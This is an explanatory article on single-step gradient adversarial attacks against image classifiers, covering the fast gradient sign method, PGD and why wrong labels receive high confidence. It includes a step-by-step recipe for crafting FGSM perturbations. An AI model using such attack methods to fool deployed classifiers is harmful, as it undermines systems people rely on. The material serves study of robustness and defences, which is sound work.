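# Single-step gradient adversarial examples and their misclassification with high confidence

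## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and picks one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the classifier pick a wrong label. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google. The network labelled it correctly. They then altered the photograph so slightly that no pixel value changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon". Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, that the network gave this wrong label with high confidence.

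The alteration looks like faint static, but Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated it from the network by computing one gradient and taking one step along it. Attacks that work this way are called single-step attacks.

### From pixels to confidence

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the length of the list turns out to matter a good deal. Most of the experiments use one of these datasets:

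- MNIST: handwritten digits in ten classes, 28 by 28 grey pixels each, so 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, including the panda.

The classifier uses this list to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In a linear classifier, the simplest case, each class has its own list of weights, one per pixel, and its logit is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them, and also outputs one logit per class.

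Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $s_k$ is the probability for class $k$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. High confidence is easy to reach because the softmax uses an exponential, so a class whose logit is 5 higher than another's has about 150 times its probability.

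The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the listed classes, and the list has no "none of these" entry unless the designer adds one. An MNIST classifier given a picture of a shoe will still divide all of the probability among the ten digits, and its least confident possible output is 10% for each.

A classifier's confidence is a number produced by its softmax, and it need not match how often the classifier is right. When the two do match, the classifier is calibrated, which means that it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it assigns confidence 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of its day were not well calibrated on several vision and language tasks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on images like those they had trained on, and tended to become more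 overconfident as the images differed more from the training data.

### The gradient with respect to the image

Training needs a measure of how badly the classifier did on an image whose right label $y$ is known. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label:

$$L = -\log s_y$$

If the right label gets probability 1, the loss is zero. At 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss depends only on the probability of the right label, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong labels.

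During training, the image stays fixed and the weights change. An algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, and then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss large (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, MIT lecture notes).

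Backpropagation computes both gradients. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule to find how the loss depends on each layer's weights and inputs. The first layer's inputs are the pixels. Ordinary training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the pixels, since it adjusts the weights and not the images, but an attacker computes it too. This requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

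In a linear classifier the result is short enough to write out. If $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other, then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (s_k - y_k)\, w_k$$

In this gradient, the weights of the right class have a minus sign, while those of each wrong class have a plus sign and are scaled by the probability that class already has. Moving the image along the gradient therefore makes it match the weights of the wrong classes better, especially those of the most likely wrong class, and match the weights of the right class worse. The expression is far longer for a deep network, but it still gives one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased and all the others stayed fixed.

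That rate holds at the image where the attacker computed it. It is a slope, and a slope may change a short distance away.

### How much change an attacker may make

Without a limit on the size of the change, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ if the classifier mislabels $x'$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most some small number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

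The meaning of the budget depends on how distance is measured. Most of the work on single-step attacks uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, regardless of how many others changed. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a maximum norm of 0.25 and a Euclidean norm of 7, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 for both.

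The scale of the pixel values also matters when comparing budgets, and it varies between papers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. Relative to the pixel range, the second is about a tenth of the first, because their CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1. They also give a reason to distrust large budgets. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy on images whose pixels an attacker could change by 0.7, but anyone allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly except by luck.

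A norm is a crude measure of whether two images look the same, and a small norm bound excludes rotations, stickers on road signs, and most of what a real attacker would try. Carlini and colleagues concede that this setting is "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a classifier which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A classifier that withstands small changes may still fail under realistic ones, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, describes resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

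### From a costly search to one step

People had been attacking machine-learning systems, spam filters in particular, well before deep learning. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image classifiers fail on changes too small to see, and introduced the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would produce a particular wrong label. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, keeping every pixel within its legal range, and repeated the optimisation to find the best balance between keeping the change small and producing the wrong label. The method worked reliably, but each image needed many gradient computations.

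An image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design and networks trained on different images. This is hard to explain if the errors come from quirks of individual networks.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient. FGSM does not look for the smallest change, but making an adversarial example with it takes about as much computation as one training update. This made it practical to train a classifier on adversarial examples made afresh against the current version of the model, a method called adversarial training.

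Later attacks went back to using many gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard, takes small steps that raise the loss and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted image, which under the maximum norm means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD can start from the original photograph or from the photograph plus random noise within the budget (a random start). FGSM and PGD are both still in ordinary use, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) introduces them as basic white-box attacks.

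### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require. An attacker without this access can sometimes succeed with a transferred attack, which exploits the overlap Szegedy and colleagues noticed between the examples that fool different classifiers. The attacker trains a separate classifier for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it, and submits the result to the target. Researchers testing a defence normally assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues borrow this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that an enemy will learn how the system works.

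The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The statement of the attack isn't a formality. Mądry and colleagues put one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network through several tests in 2017, always with the budget of 8 out of 255:

| Attack on the same network | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
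| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The rows differ only in the quality of the search; the network is the same throughout. The ideal measure is accuracy under the worst change the budget allows, but calculating it exactly usually takes too much computation for all but small networks. Measured robust accuracy can overestimate this figure but never underestimate it, because an input counts as correctly classified when the attack misses a change that would have caused an error.

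### Three places to start

Every single-step attack computes a gradient at a starting image. This image can be a photograph, a photograph with a little added noise, or pure noise, and what counts as a mistake depends on the kind of image.

A photograph has a correct label, so any other label is an error, whatever the classifier's confidence. An attacker may want a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label. Many papers count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes aren't treated as successful attacks.

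A random start changes none of this. The picture under the noise still shows a panda, so "panda" is still the correct label. The attacker adds the noise to compute the gradient at a different point. According to the MIT lecture notes, random noise of the permitted size produces a wrong label only a small fraction of the time, whereas a perturbation in a computed direction does so readily. The limit $\epsilon$ is measured from the clean photograph, so the noise and the step together may not change any pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

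A noise image is not made from a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues made theirs by drawing every pixel value independently from a normal distribution, and the result looks like television static. No label fits such an image better than any other, so the error is in the classifier's confidence. A good classifier would spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues count a mistake whenever any class receives a probability above 0.5. An image that a person sees nothing in but a classifier labels confidently is called a fooling image or, in their phrase, a "rubbish class" example.

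An attacker can also turn a noise image into adversarial noise by taking a gradient step from it. The image has no correct label to move away from, so the attacker picks a class and steps in the direction that raises its probability. A perturbation budget doesn't serve its usual purpose of preserving the image's content, because noise has none.

These definitions make it risky to compare figures for photographs with figures for noise images. In a ten-class problem, a wrong label on a photograph counts as an error even if its probability is barely above 10%, as long as no other label's is higher. The same output on a noise image would count as a success. The average confidence on mistakes therefore can't fall below 50% for noise images, whatever the classifier, but it can for photographs.

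## How one gradient step changes the label

An attacker wants the change $\eta$ that raises the loss most without exceeding the budget. For a deep network no formula gives that change directly, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves an easier problem. It replaces the loss near the photograph $x$ with a straight-line approximation:

$$L(x+\eta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + g \cdot \eta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $g \cdot \eta$ is the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's slope times its change. The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to make this sum as large as possible.

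### The best step under each norm

Under the maximum norm, each pixel value may move by up to $\epsilon$ whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore treat each one separately, raising it by $\epsilon$ where its slope is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its slope is negative:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a large slope, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

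Under the Euclidean norm, the pixels share one allowance, so it pays to spend more where the slope is steeper. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \eta$ can't exceed the length of $g$ times the length of $\eta$, and it reaches that value only when the two point the same way. The best step is then

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$$

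Suppose an image has two pixels, with slopes 0.9 and 0.1. The sign step moves both by $\epsilon$ and gains $1.00\epsilon$. A step of the same Euclidean length along the gradient gains $1.28\epsilon$, but it moves the first pixel by $1.41\epsilon$, which exceeds the maximum-norm limit of $\epsilon$.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the gain for any norm as $\epsilon$ times the size of the gradient in the dual norm. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

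In full, the attack goes like this:

1. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and choose a budget, for example $\epsilon = 8/255$.
2. Run the classifier on $x$ and compute the loss for the right label $y$.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get $g$.
4. Replace each entry of $g$ by its sign: $+1$, $-1$, or 0 if the slope is exactly zero.
5. Multiply by $\epsilon$ and add the result to $x$.
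6. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
7. Run the classifier on the result and check the label.

Clipping keeps the perturbation within its budget, since it only moves values back towards the original, but it can weaken the attack. A black pixel can't get any darker, so it contributes nothing when the gradient step would darken it. This matters most on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. The formula Goodfellow and colleagues published has no clipping step.

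### A case where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. Its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so the model computes a single score, $z = w \cdot x + b$. The first class has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the model predicts that class when $z$ is positive.

If the first class is correct, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which rises as the score $z$ falls, so the change that raises the loss most is the one that lowers $z$ most. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a negative multiple of $w$, so FGSM takes the step $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Because $z$ is linear in the pixels, this step lowers it by exactly $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and no change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can lower it further.

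Take a model with 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, in which every weight is either $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. With a budget of 8/255, and ignoring clipping, the step moves the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} = 4.82$$

The model correctly labels an image that has a score of $+2$, with 88% confidence. The step lowers the score to $-2.82$, and the model then assigns the wrong class with 94% confidence. Half the budget would have lowered the score to $-0.41$, just enough to change the label.

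Now suppose the attacker flips a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it by 8/255. Most of the effects cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so erasing a lead of 2 would take a random change of 23 standard deviations.

In this example, the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 0.13 to 0.70, but the loss reaches 2.88 because the curve steepens as the model loses confidence in the right class. The attack still works because it uses only the signs of the slopes, which are correct.

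With three or more classes, the gradient step is no longer guaranteed to be the best one, even for a linear classifier. The loss depends on several wrong classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of all of them.

### Why the number of pixels matters

If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Random signs move it by roughly $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. Choosing the signs therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel contributes only a little, so none has to change visibly.

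The same factor appears in the amount of random noise needed to change a label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial change. They extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries (the surfaces where the label changes) curve only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can use any combination of a few random directions. If the number of directions is 1% of the number of inputs, this attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one.

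*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates a linear classifier's error rate in noise to the distance of its nearest error. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value. Its nearest error is then at a Euclidean distance of 0.23 from the image, regardless of the number of pixel values. With three pixel values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072, it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A classifier can therefore label most noisy copies correctly and still mislabel an image much closer to the original.

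This does not settle whether larger images are easier to attack, since the weights and the original score may also change with $n$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the change caused by the perturbation stays the same size relative to it. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST at 28 by 28 pixels and again on images enlarged to 200 by 200. The number of pixels rose more than fiftyfold, but the perturbations needed to make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits were about equally visible.

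Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead corrected for the size of the starting weights. Networks normally start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of inputs, $n$. The effect of the sign step then grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. To test this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The sum of the absolute slopes grew as $\sqrt{n}$ even after training, so the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, although all of them had the same number of weights and about the same ordinary accuracy. Strong adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

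The two results are compatible because Tanay and Griffin's argument applies only when the weights match the image equally well at every size. Their linear classifiers learned such weights when the digits were enlarged. Random weights don't match the image at all, so their contributions to the original score partly cancel, while the contributions of the sign step all add up. Deep networks apparently keep some of this property through training.

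Enlarging a small image adds no detail, so a better test of resolution starts with large photographs and shrinks them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using three datasets and 192 trained networks at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They used an iterative attack and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The change needed fell as resolution rose, and it fell tenfold for one classifier of vegetable seeds built on the pretrained image encoder CLIP.

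Some theorists argue that such results are inevitable for any classifier in a high-dimensional space. Their proofs assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through that space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a rapidly shrinking part of it, and when they put their measurements into one of the theorems, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example was negative. The proofs therefore don't explain the trend with resolution, though the trend itself is well supported.

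### Variants of the step

The basic attack requires the correct label and succeeds if the classifier predicts any other label. Changing the loss, label or norm adapts the attack to other purposes. Below, $t$ is a target label, $\hat{y}$ is the label the classifier currently predicts, and $k$ is a wrong class.

| Variant | New image, before clipping | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted step | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t))$ | Obtain a chosen label |
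| Least-likely-class step | As above, with $t$ the class of lowest probability | Obtain a gross mistake |
| Step against the predicted label | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,\hat{y}))$ | Attack without knowing the right label |
| Raw-gradient step | $x + \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | Use a Euclidean budget |
| Margin-loss step | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x (z_k - z_y))$ | Attack a very confident classifier |

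The targeted step has a minus sign because it lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, under their iterative attack, forcing a chosen label took only modestly larger changes than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed as resolution rose. These results may not carry over to a single step, which cannot adjust its direction along the way.

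The least-likely-class step is useful on ImageNet, where many of the classes are dog breeds. An untargeted step can succeed by changing the predicted label from one terrier to another, while the least-likely-class step targets a class that is usually very different from what the photograph shows. The step is also computed without the correct label, which prevents label leaking, where a network under adversarial training learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

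Stepping against the predicted label gives the same result as FGSM when the classifier is right. If the classifier is wrong, the step moves away from the wrong label and may accidentally correct the mistake.

Some versions of the raw-gradient step add a multiple of $g$ without dividing by its length, so the size of the step depends on the classifier's confidence. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient is the weights multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, so at 99.99% confidence in the right class it is a ten-thousandth as large as the weights. Taking the sign of each component of $g$, or dividing $g$ by its length, removes this dependence.

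Extreme confidence also causes a numerical problem. When the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class, rounding can erase part or all of the gradient, and the remaining signs may be wrong. A margin loss avoids this by using the difference between two logits, which doesn't pass through the softmax. It also makes the attack exact again for linear classifiers with many classes, provided the attacker takes one step for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging. On a deep network this requires a separate gradient for every wrong class, and an attacker who can compute only one would try the class with the second-highest logit.

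### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are highly nonlinear. In their account, the errors sit in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because networks built from them are easier to train. One such component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones.

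"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers evidence beyond the success of FGSM. The researchers moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the sign direction by varying amounts and plotted the ten logits. The curves were nearly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels covered long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. This also helps to explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, because if errors fill broad regions, the direction only has to agree roughly with the second network's gradient. As a check, the researchers took examples that both a deep network and a linear softmax classifier had mislabelled, and found that the two agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when they made the same comparison with a strongly nonlinear classifier instead of the linear one.

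The success of the one-step attack is weaker evidence of linearity than these plots. It shows that the slope at $x$ is a good enough guide over a distance $\epsilon$ in one direction. The function can still bend sharply in other directions, and it can curve in this one as long as the loss keeps rising. The attack's success also does not show that linearity is the reason a misclassified point lies so close to $x$.

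Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity alone isn't enough to cause adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on these images learned to use only the right half. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey towards the other colour, and by then a person would change their answer too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

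For any linear two-class model, the smallest maximum-norm change that reaches the decision boundary is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|z|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

This is about 0.5 for the black and white images and 0.013 for the earlier worked example. A linear model is fragile when its total weight is large relative to the scores of its images, which the number of inputs alone doesn't determine.

Tanay and Griffin proposed a reason the total weight might be too large. Photographs vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put heavy weight on a direction in which its training images barely differ, with almost no effect on their labels. The decision boundary then tilts until it lies close to all the images. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes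 only 0.2% of the labels.

To produce such a tilt, they replaced 5% of the black and white images with noise. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights barely changed. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted the noise images perfectly, and its boundary turned by almost a right angle. Perturbations that looked like faint static then changed its labels. This classifier was still linear, so the experiment limits the scope of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation more than it refutes it.

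Tanay and Griffin conjectured that overfitting causes a similar tilt in deep networks, but they experimented only with linear classifiers. The networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained fit the conjecture poorly. Continuing to train them after the training loss stopped falling made them much more vulnerable, but it could also improve their accuracy on new images, whereas ordinary overfitting would reduce it.

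Other results from deep networks support the linear approximation over short distances. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of penalty and adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD. Vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, whatever the training method. But their perturbation limit was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

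Ford and colleagues compared real networks with their linear formula. For most test images, the formula used the error rate in noise to predict roughly how far away the nearest error that PGD could find would be. An adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, but an untargeted attack found one at 0.024.

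Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested the causes more directly in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained MNIST networks with stronger and weaker penalties on large weights and attacked each with FGSM. The penalty clearly affected the networks' confidence but did not consistently affect their accuracy, so they linked linearity to confident errors but not clearly to the errors themselves. The test is limited, though, because smaller weights lower confidence by making a network's outputs smaller, without necessarily making the network less linear.

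The strongest theoretical support concerns networks that have had no training at all. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights and one output, whose sign is the label. They proved that one raw-gradient step against the predicted sign changes the label with high probability, unless the network is extremely wide (or, with ReLUs, too narrow). The reasoning has three parts:

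- The output and the length of its gradient both stay at around 1 as the number of inputs $n$ grows.
- The input has length $\sqrt{n}$, so a step of length around 1 is relatively tiny.
- The gradient hardly changes until the distance moved becomes comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, so the output changes almost linearly over the whole step and crosses zero.

In their experiments, the step also worked on random networks with up to six hidden layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved a similar result for networks with many layers, and *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extended the linear argument to networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. These theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything, so overfitting can't be the only cause. We can infer little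 from them about networks whose weights move far from their starting values.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation for adversarial vulnerability. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several, including local linearity, the geometry of decision boundaries, and the use of "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. A newer proposal attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference in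 non-robust networks as in robust ones. This correlation fits the proposal but doesn't establish whether interference causes vulnerability or the reverse.

Many of these accounts can be compatible with the linear one. Overlapping features or a tilted boundary could explain why a network has steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to a person, and near-linearity would explain why one step is enough to exploit them. But linearity can't account for every adversarial example. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some adversarially trained networks resist a single gradient step but still fail when an attacker takes many, so those networks misclassify images near the original photograph that a single straight step does not reach.

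## Why the wrong label comes with high confidence

At the point where a classifier's label changes, the two leading classes have equal logits, so neither can have a probability above 50%. An adversarial example with 99% confidence must therefore lie well past that point. A single gradient step often goes that far because the logits change almost linearly along the step, and the softmax depends exponentially on the differences between logits.

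### How confidence changes along the step

In the two-class linear model with 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 lowers the score from 2 to −2.82 and gives the wrong class a probability of 94%. Doubling the budget to 16/255 doubles the change in the score, so the score falls to −7.64 and the wrong class's probability rises to 99.95%.

| Budget (out of 255) | Score | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
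| 0 | 2.00 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 4 | −0.41 | 60% |
| 8 | −2.82 | 94% |
| 12 | −5.23 | 99.5% |
| 16 | −7.64 | 99.95% |

Each extra 1/255 of budget lowers the score by 0.60 and multiplies the odds of the wrong class by 1.83. Confidence in the predicted label drops from 88% to 50% at a budget of 3.3/255, where the label changes, then rises to 90% for the wrong label by 7/255. Only budgets between 3.3/255 and 7/255 produce a mistake with less than 90% confidence.

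FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ even when a smaller change would have changed the label, and the extra movement raises the model's confidence in the wrong label. If the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, this model's confidence would be barely above 50%.

More classes can make high confidence harder to reach. If the leading class is ahead of every other class by at least $d$, its confidence is at least

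$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-d}}$$

A lead of 4.4 guarantees 90% confidence among ten classes, but with 1,000 classes the lead may have to be 9.1.

Deep networks aren't linear, but when Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's logits for an MNIST 4, the curves were nearly straight, much like those of a linear model. The network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, labelled the image correctly only in a narrow range around the original. Beyond that range the logits kept separating, and the predictions became extreme as the digit became unrecognisable. A maxout network consists of linear pieces, so some straightness is guaranteed, but the plot shows that the pieces were long enough for one wrong class's logit to rise far above the others, at least for this digit and this network.

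The dip and recovery in the table also appear in averages over many images. When Li and colleagues attacked small MNIST networks with FGSM in 2020, average confidence over the attacked images fell as the budget grew, then rose slightly near $\epsilon = 0.14$. They attribute the rise to most images having moved from a phase in which the right label loses probability to one in which a wrong label gains it.

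Li and colleagues also tested how much the softmax itself contributes. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the right label loses has to go to other labels. They replaced the softmax with ten separate sigmoid functions, each of which gives one class a probability between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Confidence on attacked images was lower, as they had predicted. But they also had to change the training loss, so the sum-to-one rule may not account for the whole difference.

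### The measurements of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to whole test sets and recorded each classifier's error rate and its confidence on the examples it misclassified. Softmax regression, in the first row, is a linear classifier followed by a softmax.

| Classifier | Images | Budget | Errors | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
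| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. A change of that size is easy to see, although the researchers note that people can still read the digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images before training so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

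The confidence column averages only over the images that the classifier mislabelled, so a classifier that made a single mistake with 99% confidence would score 99%. A classifier can therefore have a higher error rate than another but lower average confidence. Softmax regression made the most errors, but its average confidence on them was 18 percentage points below that of the ordinary maxout network.

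The maxout network's average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes means that most of them were made with high confidence. Since no confidence can exceed 100%, at least 76% of the mistakes must have had a confidence of 90% or more. These make up about two-thirds of the attacked test images. An average of 79.3% or 81.4% could come from a mixture of confident and less confident mistakes, and it doesn't show that any of them reached 90%.

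The panda example is a single image chosen as an illustration, and its perturbation budget was far smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. These probabilities imply that the gibbon logit rose by at least 5.2 relative to the panda logit. When the researchers gave the network the perturbation alone, it classified it as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The perturbation therefore doesn't contain a gibbon that the network recognises, and the high confidence comes from adding it to the photograph.

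Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on randomly perturbed digits had almost no effect on the error rate. When Goodfellow and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel by $\epsilon$ at random, the trained network mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.3%. When they instead added random noise of any size up to $\epsilon$, the figures were 90.4% and 97.8%. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so the network seldom trains on the kind of change that FGSM makes.

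The last row of the table is the exception. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network compares the image with a stored centre for each class, and its response falls towards zero as the image moves away from that centre in any direction. FGSM caused errors on more than half of the digits, but the average confidence on the misclassified digits was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. These figures are not strictly comparable with the other rows, because the RBF network gives each class a separate probability and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A softmax over ten classes always gives its predicted class at least 10%.

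Still, the contrast fits the linear explanation of confidence, because moving an image further in one direction cannot keep raising an RBF unit's response. But RBF units don't generalise well, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar properties, every version that resisted the perturbations had a high error rate on its training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

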